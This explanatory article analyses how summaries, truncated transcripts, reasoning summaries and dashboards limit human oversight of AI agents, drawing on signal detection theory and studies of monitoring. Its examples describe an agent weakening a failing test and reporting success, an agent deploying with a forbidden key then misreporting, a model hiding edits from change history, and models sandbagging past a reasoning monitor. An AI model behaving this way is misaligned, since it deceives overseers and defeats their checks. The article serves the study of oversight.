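# How Summaries, Truncated Transcripts and Dashboards Limit Human Oversight of AI

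## What does a human overseer of an AI system actually see?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers, defines oversight by its aim of reducing risks sufficiently. One of the report's conditions for success is "epistemic access", which means that overseers have a way to learn the relevant facts about what the system is doing.

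For a program that scores loan applications, those facts may fit on a page. Newer systems work through long jobs on their own, and the person responsible for the result tends to see only a small part of what happened, such as a closing message, a summary or a score. Two jobs can look identical in that part even when they differ in a way this person would care about.

### Agents and their records

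*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the firm Meridian Labs, uses "AI model" for a fixed set of numerical weights and "AI agent" for a model that has tools and can act with them. A coding agent, for instance, takes a request from a developer, opens and edits the project's files, runs the tests and reports back.

The record of a task is everything the surrounding software logs about it. *Wink* (2026), a paper on coding agents that misbehave, describes such a log as a sequence of the user's messages, the agent's messages and reasoning, its tool calls, and the result of each call. A channel is the process that turns the record into a view, which is what the overseer sees. The overseer is the person who uses the view to judge whether the agent's behavior was acceptable, sometimes with help from a monitoring model.

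*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) covers 3,973 runs in which agents tried to fix software bugs, and shows how long their records can be. The average log had 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters. At six characters a word, that is half a million words, which would take more than thirty hours to read for one task. Shortening a record is not in itself a mistake, because much of the length is repetition. Graphs of the same runs that merge repeated actions averaged about 35 nodes each.

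Longer jobs are harder to oversee. Pilditch and colleagues examined a run in which an agent wrote a machine-learning paper. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (word fragments), and 89 percent of them came from sub-agents that the main agent had given parts of the work. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to that volume.

### Why overseers see only part

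Even people with access to the whole record seldom read it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents regularly. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They did most of their checking afterwards, often by skimming the agent's account of its changes or taking passing tests as proof that the code was correct. There were exceptions, including one developer who read and approved every line. The interviews are weak evidence about how people oversee runs that last for days, because participants mostly gave their agents small tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers.

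Users seem to want to catch subtle errors without watching every step. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, of whom 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a leading concern and 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), users of an interface that offered detailed traces typically began with an overview, found the part relevant to their question, and inspected it. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it works poorly for finding a step that nobody thought to ask about.

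More display space would not solve the problem. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) builds on the argument that showing all of an agent's activity is infeasible, and that useful visibility depends on the user, the task and the context. Privacy also limits what an overseer can see, and Langer and colleagues list it among the technical challenges of oversight. The seminar participants discussed control rooms from which staff could look in on patients' conversations with a therapy chatbot, but a patient may not want a stranger to read the full record.

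Companies also withhold part of the record, above all the reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes models that produce internal reasoning tokens before they respond. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, written about the older models o3 and o4-mini, says that users get only summaries of these tokens for safety reasons. Anthropic likewise returns at most a readable summary, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning that the user passes back in later turns. The Chinese edition of Anthropic's guide to extended thinking says the purpose of summarizing is "preventing misuse". Misuse could include a rival training its own model on the traces, so safety and commercial secrecy are hard to distinguish as motives here. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw reasoning of a model whose weights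 anyone can download, a feature the company's hosted models lack.

### One bug, two records

In a hypothetical case, a shop's payment code sometimes charges a customer twice because it resends payment requests that time out. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The project has 40 automated tests.

In record A, the agent finds the cause of the bug, changes the code that handles retries, and runs the tests. All 40 pass, and the bug is gone.

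In record B the agent makes a similar change, but it works only for card payments, so customers who pay by bank transfer can still pay twice. One test fails because of this. The agent then edits that test so that it no longer counts the charges on a bank transfer. When the agent runs the tests again, all 40 pass.

Both records end with the message "Fixed the bug, all 40 tests pass." In record B, all 40 tests do pass, but the bug is not fixed. This is subtly misaligned behavior, which departs from what the user wants but produces a result that looks acceptable. The edit to the test is the decisive step that distinguishes record B from record A.

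The table gives plausible views of the two records through six common channels.

| Channel | View of record A | View of record B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | "Fixed the bug, all 40 tests pass." | "Fixed the bug, all 40 tests pass." |
| Summary by another model | Edits: retry code | Edits: retry code, one test |
| Reasoning summary | Traced the double charge to the retry code, changed it, ran the tests | Traced the double charge to the retry code, changed it, brought a test into line, ran the tests |
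| Truncated transcript, middle removed | The request, the first files opened, the last test run | The request, the first files opened, the last test run |
| Outcome score | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Dashboard over many sessions | One more completed task | One more completed task |

A self-report is the agent's own account of what it did. It takes the overseer almost no effort to read, but the agent under review wrote it. Researchers have measured what such accounts omit, and the payment case is a plausible example.

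When a second model writes the summary, the result depends on its instructions. The summarizer in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) fills in four fields for each run: the goal of the task, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. It is instructed to describe observable actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct. Such a summary could well mention the edited test in record B, but it would not call the edit suspicious. Since honest agents also update tests, an overseer might not investigate it.

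The reasoning summary sits at some distance from what happened inside the model. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort the available evidence into four tiers of access:

- internal computation, such as the activations inside the network
- the raw reasoning trace, the text that the model generates before its answer
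- a processed trace, such as a provider's summary
- the explanation that an interface presents to the user

Each step down the list can lose information or add distortion. A provider's summary may drop hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. If the raw trace in record B contained the sentence "The bank-transfer test still fails, so I'll relax it," the summary's phrase "brought a test into line" would omit the model's admission that it planned to relax a failing test. Access to the raw trace would help here, though a raw trace may also leave out or misstate what drove the model's answer.

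Truncation is cruder, although it can be elaborate. The system in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) prepares records for a judge model that can read only a limited amount of text. It removes redundant material, ranks the remaining steps by priority, and shortens the longest outputs, starting with those of lowest priority. If the text is still too long, it cuts off the excess. Whether the overseer learns of the edited test depends on where the edit appears in the record.

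An outcome score records only one fact about the end state. In the payment case, the score is misleading because the agent in record B weakened the test that produces it. The weakened test was visible in the code changes, which were one click away. Developers who read test results instead of the code, as several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants did, have in effect chosen to rely on an outcome score.

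Dashboards aggregate data from many tasks, and some problems are visible only in the aggregate. On platforms that match applicants to jobs, for example, long-run discrimination may not be visible in any single decision. The seminar's working group on this case wanted dashboards that show both aggregate and individual data. A dashboard that shows only totals gives the overseer of the payment code no reason to open record B.

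### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Suppose agents complete 1,000 such repairs in a month, and 50 of them resemble record B, so the base rate of misaligned cases is 5 percent. An overseer who reads the code changes flags 45 of the 50, a hit rate of 90 percent. The overseer also flags 19 of the 950 good repairs, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, perhaps because the agent updated a test for a sound reason.

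Of the 64 flags, 45 are correct. If the base rate fell to half a percent, the same hit and false-alarm rates would produce four or five hits and about twenty false alarms, so roughly four in five flags would fall on honest repairs. An overseer working through that list may reasonably start to doubt it, even though the reading is as good as before. How much each error matters depends on the setting. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, contrasts a bank that blocks a legitimate payment with a clinic that misses a breast cancer.

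If the overseer can no longer see the code, only a closing message that is the same for all 1,000 repairs, nothing distinguishes the bad repairs from the good ones. An overseer who flags one repair in ten at random will catch about 5 of the 50 bad ones and flag about 95 of the 950 good ones, or 10 percent of each. Flagging more repairs raises both rates equally, so to catch every bad repair, the overseer has to flag every good one too. Even an ideal observer, a hypothetical judge who makes the best possible use of the evidence in a view, could not flag bad repairs at a higher rate than good ones.

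### Three ways to miss the weakened test

**Some events are never logged.** If a sub-agent edits a test but the software stores only the sub-agent's final reply, no summary or interface can recover the edit. Pilditch and colleagues give the example of a tool failure that the transcript does not record, and they propose adding such events to future logs.

**The channel hid the edit.** The full record contains the agent's edit, but the view shown to the reader omits it or describes it too vaguely to recognize. This is the central case in studying summaries, truncated transcripts and dashboards, because the oversight tool itself keeps the reader from seeing what happened. It can also be fixed without changing the agent or the reader.

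Reviewers can miss an error even when they have the evidence to catch it. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three AI models everything it should have needed to check another model's analysis of possible security flaws: the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer. Across analyses by three different models, the jury labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. One of the analyses blamed a memory overflow on null characters embedded in a piece of text. The jury accepted this unanimously, but human reviewers rejected it because all the functions involved stop at the same null character. The sample is small and the jurors were models, but they already had the evidence, so a better view would not obviously have helped them.

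An overseer who has only the view can find it difficult to tell these failures apart. In the paper-writing run, a model labeled each of the main agent's 580 outputs by research activity and marked only two as "Hypothesising". The agent may have formed few hypotheses, or the procedure may have missed some because it allowed only one main label per output. Pilditch and colleagues add that some scientific reasoning may never have appeared in the transcript. To find out, an overseer has to check the record, and sometimes the logging software.

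### What European guidance expects

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets oversight requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and credit. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as of July 2026, overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it, and override or stop the system. The coding agent in the payment example would probably not count as high-risk, but an overseer who sees only "all 40 tests pass" cannot detect the anomaly in record B.

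The EDPS offers practical guidance rather than legal interpretation. It recommends that operators have the information they need to understand and evaluate a system's decisions, along with time, training and real authority to overrule it. The interface should not overload them, but its language should not be over-simplified. To support the warning about over-simplifying, the EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians in which incorrect treatment recommendations, accompanied by limited but easily understood explanations, made the clinicians' choices less accurate.

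Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not specify how much of a record an overseer's view has to preserve. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for the uses the law lists and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

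## What is an ideal observer, and what does it measure?

Whether a view preserves enough of a record depends on what a reader could learn from it, but readers differ in skill, patience and suspicion. Judging the view by its ideal observer removes those differences. This observer knows how often each piece of evidence occurs in each kind of case, but it still makes mistakes when the evidence is ambiguous. Its unavoidable mistakes measure how well the evidence in the view distinguishes one kind of case from another.

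### Faint lights and radar

The idea came into vision research through the physics of faint lights. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number from even a steady lamp varies from moment to moment. If a background sends 100 photons to a detector on average, the count has a standard deviation of 10, the square root of 100. Even a perfect detector can therefore easily confuse a spot that adds 10 photons with a random rise in the background. Against a background of 10,000 photons, the spot would have to add 100 photons to be equally detectable. De Vries and Rose worked out this square-root law in the 1940s. According to Geisler's *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations* (1989), they were the first to apply an ideal observer to human vision.

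Radar researchers, who had to tell aircraft from noise on a screen, did much of the early work on the general theory, called signal detection theory. Psychologists adopted it in the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets wrote the classic account in 1966. They argued that older methods could not separate how well people perceive something from how willing they are to report it. Horace Barlow and others then compared people with ideal observers at visual tasks such as spotting mirror symmetry.

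People often do worse than the ideal observer, and Geisler thinks this is one reason, though a bad one, that vision scientists neglected the theory for so long. The ideal observer describes the physical limits on performance, so when people do worse, it shows that they lose more information than those limits account for.

### Likelihood ratios and the criterion

Signal detection theory starts with two classes of cases. In the payment example, these are the 50 bad repairs and the 950 good ones that agents complete in a month. Suppose another model summarizes each repair and the overseer sees only the summaries, which mention an edited test for 40 of the bad repairs and 95 of the good ones.

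The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability in a misaligned case divided by its probability in an acceptable one. A summary that mentions an edited test has a ratio of 80 percent to 10 percent, or 8. A summary that doesn't mention one has a ratio of 20 percent to 90 percent, or about 0.22, which makes misalignment less likely. Evidence with a ratio of 1, such as the closing message that reads the same for every repair, doesn't help distinguish the two cases.

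The criterion is the likelihood ratio above which a judge flags a case. Its best position depends on the base rate and on the cost of each error:

criterion = (share of good cases ÷ share of bad cases) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

With 950 good repairs and 50 bad ones, the first factor is 19. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the criterion is also 19 and the ideal observer flags nothing, because flagging every summary that mentions an edited test would prevent 40 misses but cause 95 false alarms. Once a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging those summaries becomes worthwhile, even though the evidence is the same.

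Because the relative harm of misses and false alarms varies, it helps to describe a view across all possible criteria. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve does this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each criterion. For the summaries, it runs from the corner where the judge flags nothing, through a point with 80 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms, to the corner where the judge flags everything. A view that carries no information gives a straight diagonal. The largest vertical gap between the curve and that diagonal, 70 percentage points here, is the total variation distance, one measure of how much any judge could detect from the view.

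The area under the curve, or AUC, is 0.5 for a worthless view and 1 for a perfect one. For the summaries, it is 0.85. The AUC is also the probability that the ideal observer, given one case of each class, correctly identifies which is which. Purushothaman and Casagrande (2013) derive this in *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses*, a paper about reading signals from nerve cells. The observer is correct when the misaligned case gives stronger evidence than the acceptable one. If the acceptable case's evidence is the criterion, the probability of this is the hit rate, and averaging the hit rate over all acceptable cases gives the area.

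In 72 percent of pairs, only the bad repair's summary mentions an edited test, so the observer chooses correctly. In another 26 percent, the two summaries look alike, so the observer guesses and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore 85 percent.

### Why no judge of the same evidence does better

Suppose the ideal observer flags every view with a likelihood ratio above 4, and a rival wants more hits with the same false-alarm rate. The rival has to flag some views that the ideal observer doesn't and, to keep false alarms constant, leave unflagged some views that the ideal observer flags.

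Suppose each of these two groups of views contains 1 percent of all acceptable cases. The views the rival adds have ratios of 4 or less, so they contain at most 4 percent of the misaligned cases. The views it drops have ratios above 4, so they contain more than 4 percent, and the exchange leaves the rival with fewer hits. The same reasoning works for any criterion, and the general result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

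The lemma applies to an expert, a committee or a more capable AI model, as long as they judge the same evidence. A developer who remembers that the bank-transfer test failed last week has evidence from outside the view, and could do better than an ideal observer who has only the view. Anyone who uses the lemma to call something undetectable therefore has to say what else the overseer knows.

### Sensitivity, or d′

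An edited test is either in the summary or absent from it, but most evidence comes in degrees. A test edit can look slightly odd or very odd. The standard model treats the strength of the evidence as a bell curve for each class, with the same spread, and the misaligned curve lies further to the right. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Researchers calculate it from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

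d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The overseer who read the code changes flagged 90 percent of the bad repairs and 2 percent of the good ones. The z values are about 1.28 and −2.05, so d′ is about 3.3. The formula fails if either rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, which easily happens with few cases. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half a case to a count of zero or subtracting half a case from a full count.

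Two overseers who behave very differently can be equally good at telling bad repairs from good ones. Anna flags 84 percent of bad repairs and 16 percent of good ones, while Ben flags 50 percent of the bad and 2 percent of the good. Both have a sensitivity, or d′, of about 2, but Ben requires stronger evidence before he flags a repair. Counting correct verdicts would be misleading, because Ben gets about 95 percent of the month's repairs right and Anna only 84 percent, yet a colleague who never flags anything would also get 95 percent right.

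Under the bell-curve model, d′ determines the AUC. A d′ of 1 gives an AUC of about 0.76, and a d′ of 2 gives about 0.92. Real ROC curves are often lopsided because one class varies more than the other, and in those cases the AUC is a safer measure than d′.

### How efficiently do people read?

Efficiency compares a real reader with the ideal observer on the same view:

efficiency = (reader's d′ ÷ ideal observer's d′)²

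When evidence consists of many independent samples, the ideal observer's d′ grows with the square root of their number. Because efficiency is the square of the ratio of the reader's d′ to the ideal observer's, a reader with an efficiency of 25 percent performs as well as an ideal observer given a quarter of the samples.

Legge, Gu and Luebker (1989), in *Efficiency of graphical perception*, used this measure to compare ways of displaying data. In each trial, an observer saw two sets of numbers, drawn at random from two bell curves whose means were one standard deviation apart, and had to pick the set from the curve with the higher mean. The screen showed the sets as columns of figures, as dots at different heights or as bars of different brightness. Each set had between 1 and 20 values, and the display lasted 0.3 or 1 second. Two highly practiced observers took part, and each measurement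 used at least 600 trials.

The ideal observer in this task averages each set and picks the higher average. With N values per set, its d′ is √N, so four values give a d′ of 2. It does equally well with all three displays because they show essentially the same numbers.

The human observers' efficiency was around 60 percent for dots, lower for bars and lowest for figures, where it could fall below 10 percent. In one comparison, an observer judged sets of ten values in 0.3 seconds with an efficiency of 60 percent for dots and 16 percent for figures. An ideal observer would do as well using only six of the ten dots, or fewer than two of the ten figures. Efficiency was close to 100 percent when each set had a single value, so poor eyesight was not the cause of the lower efficiencies.

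Legge and colleagues also worked out why numerals were so hard. If a reader takes in numerals one after another at a fixed rate and uses them perfectly, efficiency equals the number read divided by the number shown. Efficiency should then be proportional to viewing time and inversely proportional to the length of the column. The results came close to this pattern, and for columns of ten, increasing the viewing time to one second raised the same observer's efficiency from 16 to 34 percent. A further test varied the spread of the numbers to distinguish failing to read values from making errors with them. It suggested that the observers read few of the numerals but made almost no errors with those they did read. With bars, the observers themselves seemed to introduce imprecision.

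The experiment shows that efficiency can be measured, and that people can use most of the evidence in one display but waste most of the same evidence in another. It tested only two practiced observers, who saw each display for one second, so we can infer little from it about how efficiently a developer reads an agent's summary.

People can come closer to the ideal observer on a harder task. Abbey and Eckstein (2014), in *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, asked five people to find a faint blob in visual noise. In one task, a cross marked the only place where the blob could be, and people said whether it was there. In the other, the blob could be anywhere in a large square, and they had to click on it. The search required about twice as much contrast for the same accuracy, but average efficiency rose from 35–59 percent to 63–82 percent, depending on the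 noise. One explanation is that people cannot make full use of an exact location, so removing it reduces their performance less than the ideal observer's.

Judged by accuracy alone, people would have seemed simply worse at searching. Pelli, Majaj and colleagues (2009) note in *Grouping in object recognition* that, in general, efficiency factors out a task's intrinsic difficulty and leaves a measure of human ability. They tested two people on letters built from small striped patches. Efficiency fell as the patches strayed from a smooth line, although both people had trained on the distorted alphabets and the ideal observer was given each letter's exact shape.

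### Locating the loss

A low score on a visual task could come from the light, the lens, the retina or the brain. Geisler's sequential ideal observer analysis separates these possibilities. It requires a complete description of the stimuli, including their random variation, and a quantitative model of each processing stage. For each stage, the researcher then computes the performance of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of that stage's output. A drop in performance across a stage reflects information lost there. Any gap between the last ideal observer's performance and the person's comes from stages that the model leaves out.

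Color vision is Geisler's classic example of information being lost at a known stage. The eye has three types of cone, each with its own pigment, and two physically different lights can look identical if they have the same effect on each type. Paying closer attention can't recover the difference, because later stages of vision never receive it.

Later work has applied the method to living nerve cells. *Temporal information loss in the macaque early visual system* measures how much of monkeys' sensitivity to flickering light is lost at each of three steps: from absorbed photons to currents in the cones, from those currents to signals in a relay station in the brain, and from those signals to the animals' behavior.

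Human oversight of AI has a similar sequence, from record to view to reader. One could compute an ideal observer's d′ on the record and on the view, then measure the reader's d′. The overall result divides into two factors:

(d′ reader ÷ d′ record)² = (d′ view ÷ d′ record)² × (d′ reader ÷ d′ view)²

The first factor on the right is the share that the channel preserves, and the second is the reader's efficiency.

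Suppose an overseer in the payment case can score four cues from the full record: how far a test edit loosens the check, how little of the retry code the fix touches, how long the agent struggled with the failing test, and how few payment types it tried. Each cue alone has a d′ of 1, and the cues are independent within each class of repair.

An ideal observer adds the four scores. The difference between the two class means grows from 1 to 4, but the standard deviation only doubles, because independent variations partly cancel. The combined d′ is 4 ÷ 2, or 2. If the channel preserves only one cue, d′ drops to 1, and the AUC falls from about 0.92 to about 0.76. In the table, each reader's criterion produces false alarms on 16 percent of good repairs, or about 151 a month.

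| View and reader | Ideal observer's d′ | Reader's d′ | Reader's efficiency | Bad repairs caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, perfect reader | 2 | 2 | 100% | 42 |
| Full record, weaker reader | 2 | 1 | 25% | 25 |
| One-cue view, perfect reader | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25 |
| One-cue view, weaker reader | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 15 |

The two middle rows have identical results but need different remedies. The weaker reader of the full record could improve with training, more time or a better layout. The perfect reader of the one-cue view already does as well as that view allows, so only a change to the channel would improve the result.

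Combining cues helps much less when they are not independent. If every pair of cues had a correlation of 0.5 within each class, the four together would give a d′ of only about 1.3. Four rewordings of the same cue would still give 1, so a dashboard with four warning lights that all respond to the edited test is no better than one with a single light.

The real computation would be far harder than this example. Geisler warns that measuring the information in most real-world tasks may be impossible, because it depends on every stimulus that might occur and how often each does. The text in agents' records varies almost without limit, so an ideal observer for them has to be estimated, and the estimate will have gaps. No published study appears to have computed one for a working oversight interface.

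### Overseers as signal detectors

Researchers on human oversight already use the part of this theory that describes people. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. They describe an overseer by sensitivity, which is how well the person can detect errors, and response bias, which is the person's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Anna and Ben have the same sensitivity but different response biases.

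The theory applies easily to inaccuracy, since a diagnosis is either right or wrong, but unfairness depends on a standard. If one overseer of a hiring tool expects equal acceptance rates for men and women, and another expects equal error rates, a hit for one may be a false alarm for the other. Langer, Baum and Schlicker therefore say that someone has to choose the standard before anyone can measure detection. The same applies to an ideal observer, which cannot compute a likelihood ratio until someone has defined the two classes.

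They also argue that features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list, organized around three conditions for successful monitoring: relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. Poor interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention make cues harder to notice, which would lower sensitivity. Interpretation depends partly on people's prior beliefs and on how bad they think the consequences of errors and interventions would be, which would mostly shift response bias. Productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs probably also shift it.

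Measuring both quantities can reveal problems that measuring accuracy alone would miss. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes two forensic analysts who use different AI tools to search thousands of files for suspects. Each tool may change how much evidence its user requires, so the analysts can make different kinds of error even if their overall performance is the same.

We can't tell from either quantity whether an overseer could have done better. A d′ of 1 might mean that the overseer read carelessly, or that the view didn't contain enough information to do better. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the cues that are available from those that are noticed, but their framework doesn't quantify availability. The performance of an ideal observer given the same view would provide that measure.

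A recent experiment shows why that number would be useful. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally zero, and the participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 to 58 percent. Half of the participants also gave a verdict before they saw the AI's, and those unaided verdicts did not get significantly worse. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

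An ideal observer does at least as well as any reader of the same evidence. Schlicker and colleagues did not compute one, but the performance of their unaided physicians gives a lower limit for it. In the last three blocks, unaided physicians outperformed physicians with the AI. The recordings therefore contained enough information for better diagnoses, and at least part of the loss in performance came from how people combined that information with bad advice.

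Noticing the decline in the AI's accuracy is a separate task, and a rough calculation suggests that missing it is sometimes excusable. Suppose a physician classifies three in four recordings correctly and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. In a block of 10 recordings, the physician would disagree with the AI on about 3 when the AI is 90 percent accurate, 4 or 5 when it is 60 percent accurate, and 7 or 8 when it is always wrong. If the physician relies only on the number of disagreements in a block, the fall from 90 to 60 percent has a d′ of about 1, so even someone who counted perfectly would often miss it. The fall from 90 percent to zero has a d′ of about 3, so the evidence is probably strong enough to notice it. Better training or an alert might help physicians notice a complete failure. Pooling cases would be more useful for detecting the smaller decline, because the same count over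 100 recordings would have a d′ of about 3.

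## Which differences does a channel make impossible or hard to detect?

Some channels completely remove the difference between good and bad cases, so even an ideal observer couldn't find it by pooling many cases. Others leave a faint difference that can be detected across enough cases. An overseer who sees nothing wrong can't tell from what the channel shows alone whether the difference is faint or has been removed.

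### Lights and textures that look the same

Metamers are lights or images that differ physically but look identical. *MAME*, a paper on human and artificial vision, uses the word for any inputs that a given person or model processes as equivalent.

*Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Isaac Newton, who noted that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same color as a single wavelength. Scientists inferred from such matches that human color vision has only three dimensions, more than a century before physiologists found the three types of cone.

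Suppose an instrument measures a light's power at 31 wavelengths. Each of the eye's three types of cone responds to a weighted sum of those 31 numbers, so the eye passes on only three numbers. That leaves 28 independent ways to alter the light without changing any cone's response, as long as no power falls below zero.

Later stages of vision can add new metamers, because images that differ at the cones may still match further along. But those stages can't distinguish images that already match at the cones. Similarly, if a dashboard draws only on summaries, it can't show any difference between two records with the same summary.

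People also lose spatial detail away from the center of gaze. *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (Wallis, Funke and colleagues, 2019) describes and tests a model of this loss built by Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli. The model covers the visual field with overlapping regions that grow with distance from the center of gaze. In each region, it keeps statistics about texture and discards the exact arrangement. Freeman and Simoncelli generated new images that shared a photograph's statistics but were otherwise random. People could not tell two of these images apart when each region's diameter was up to about half its distance from the center of gaze. That ratio matches the receptive fields of cells in V2, an early area of the visual cortex.

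A summary of an agent's work can also leave out the order of events. "Edited the retry code and one test, ran the tests twice" could describe an agent that updated the test first because the requirements had changed, or one that saw the test fail and then weakened it. Overseers would need to know the order to tell these cases apart.

### Records that share a view

Records A and B in the payment example look the same to anyone who reads only the closing message or the test score. A score out of 40 has 41 possible values, so it sorts all the records agents could produce into at most 41 groups.

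Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory of oversight on this kind of sorting. The paper is mainly about whether tests can show that a model lacks an ability, but its basic results apply to any observer. Mahran describes an observer by a partition of all possible inputs into cells. The observer can't tell apart inputs in the same cell.

The central assumption is that an observer's response to an input depends only on which cell the input is in, so the observer must give the same verdict, flag or self-report for every input in a cell. For example, if records A and B share a cell, an overseer who flags B also flags A.

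In Mahran's worked example, a judge grades solutions to a problem. The reasoning is either valid or flawed, and the final answer is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. No rubric based only on the final answer, however long, can separate the two.

This result nearly restates the assumption, but it rules out several popular remedies. If the reviewer sees only the closing message, neither a more capable reviewing model nor stricter instructions will reveal record B.

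The theory assumes observers who remember nothing from one case to the next and who can tell any two cases apart either always or never. It therefore describes a test score better than a person, because people remember earlier cases and perceive small differences unreliably. Mahran leaves open whether the results extend to noisy, graded perception.

### When a second monitor helps

Suppose we add a second judge who sees only whether the reasoning is valid. This judge has just two cells, valid and invalid, and can't check answers. But together the two judges can distinguish all 20 solutions, because any two solutions differ in the answer, the validity of the reasoning, or both.

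Mahran proves that adding a monitor increases what a group can distinguish if and only if the monitor separates at least one pair of inputs that no existing member of the group separates, regardless of the monitor's overall quality. For example, if an overseer of the payment code already has the closing message and the test score, the dashboard of completed tasks doesn't help them tell records A and B apart, but a bare list of edited files would.

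The rule also limits what an overseer gains by asking one AI judge the same question many times. The repeated verdicts share a partition, so averaging them can't reveal a difference that the judge never detects, though it may reduce random error, which the theory doesn't model. Using several different models may also help less than using the same number of independent judges. Mahran cites a finding by Shashwat Goel and colleagues that AI models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

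### Channels that the agent controls

An agent writes its own closing message, so it can choose which record the message seems to describe. Mahran works out how far this can mislead an overseer who reads several channels and checks that they are consistent, meaning that a single possible situation would produce them all.

An agent can pass off one situation as another only if every channel outside its control looks the same in both. Otherwise, its false report contradicts what at least one of those channels shows.

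Suppose the development platform keeps a list of edited files, and the agent can't alter that list. If the agent in record B claims that it edited only the retry code, the list shows that the claim is false. But a claim that it corrected a comment in the test file is consistent with the list, which shows only that the file changed. The overseer needs to see the content of the edit, from a source that the agent doesn't write, to catch this lie. Asking the agent for a fuller explanation doesn't help, because the agent controls that text too.

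An agent's messages can hide an action it has already taken, a pattern that *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found in simulated office tasks. In one run, an agent deployed software with a colleague's personal key, which the rules forbade. It then asked for permission as if the deployment had not happened yet. When the colleague refused, the agent reported that the deployment could not proceed. The request and the report were consistent with each other, and only the log of the simulated system showed that the software was already running.

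Mahran's bound depends on two conditions, and both can fail. The overseer has to compare the channels, which takes time, and the independent channels have to stay accurate whatever the agent does. A log isn't independent if the agent can rewrite it. Fayyazi and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports that earlier versions of the model hid unauthorized edits from the change history.

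A model's reasoning trace is a harder case. The model writes both the trace and the answer, but the same computation produces them, so altering one may disturb the other. Mahran discusses an experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel (2025) in which models deliberately underperformed while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The monitor approved 2–6 percent of the successful attempts when the models didn't know about the monitoring and 16–36 percent when they did. Most models also became worse at underperforming when they tried to hide it. The trace therefore gave the monitor evidence, even though the models wrote it and some knew it was being monitored.

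### Before the decisive fact appears

A view can also be uninformative because the record doesn't yet contain the fact that matters. Fayyazi and colleagues studied this with pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as a line in a policy or the status of a ticket. That fact makes the same action permissible in one version and a violation in the other. Both versions use the same tools and the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices.

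Until the agent reads the decisive fact, the two versions can't diverge. The agent starts with the same text and seed in both, so it takes the same first action, gets the same response from the environment, and continues identically. At every step before the fact appears, a monitor therefore receives the same material in both versions. It has to flag them equally often, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. Fayyazi and colleagues call this the observability bound.

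The bound applies even to monitors that read the model's internal activations, because the text and the model's weights determine those activations. In the experiments, the AUC was 0.48–0.51 for violations agents committed before they saw the fact and 0.77–0.95 for those committed afterwards. Because the bound is proven, the near-0.5 figures are mainly a check on the experiment. A higher value would have suggested that something besides the decisive fact distinguished the two versions.

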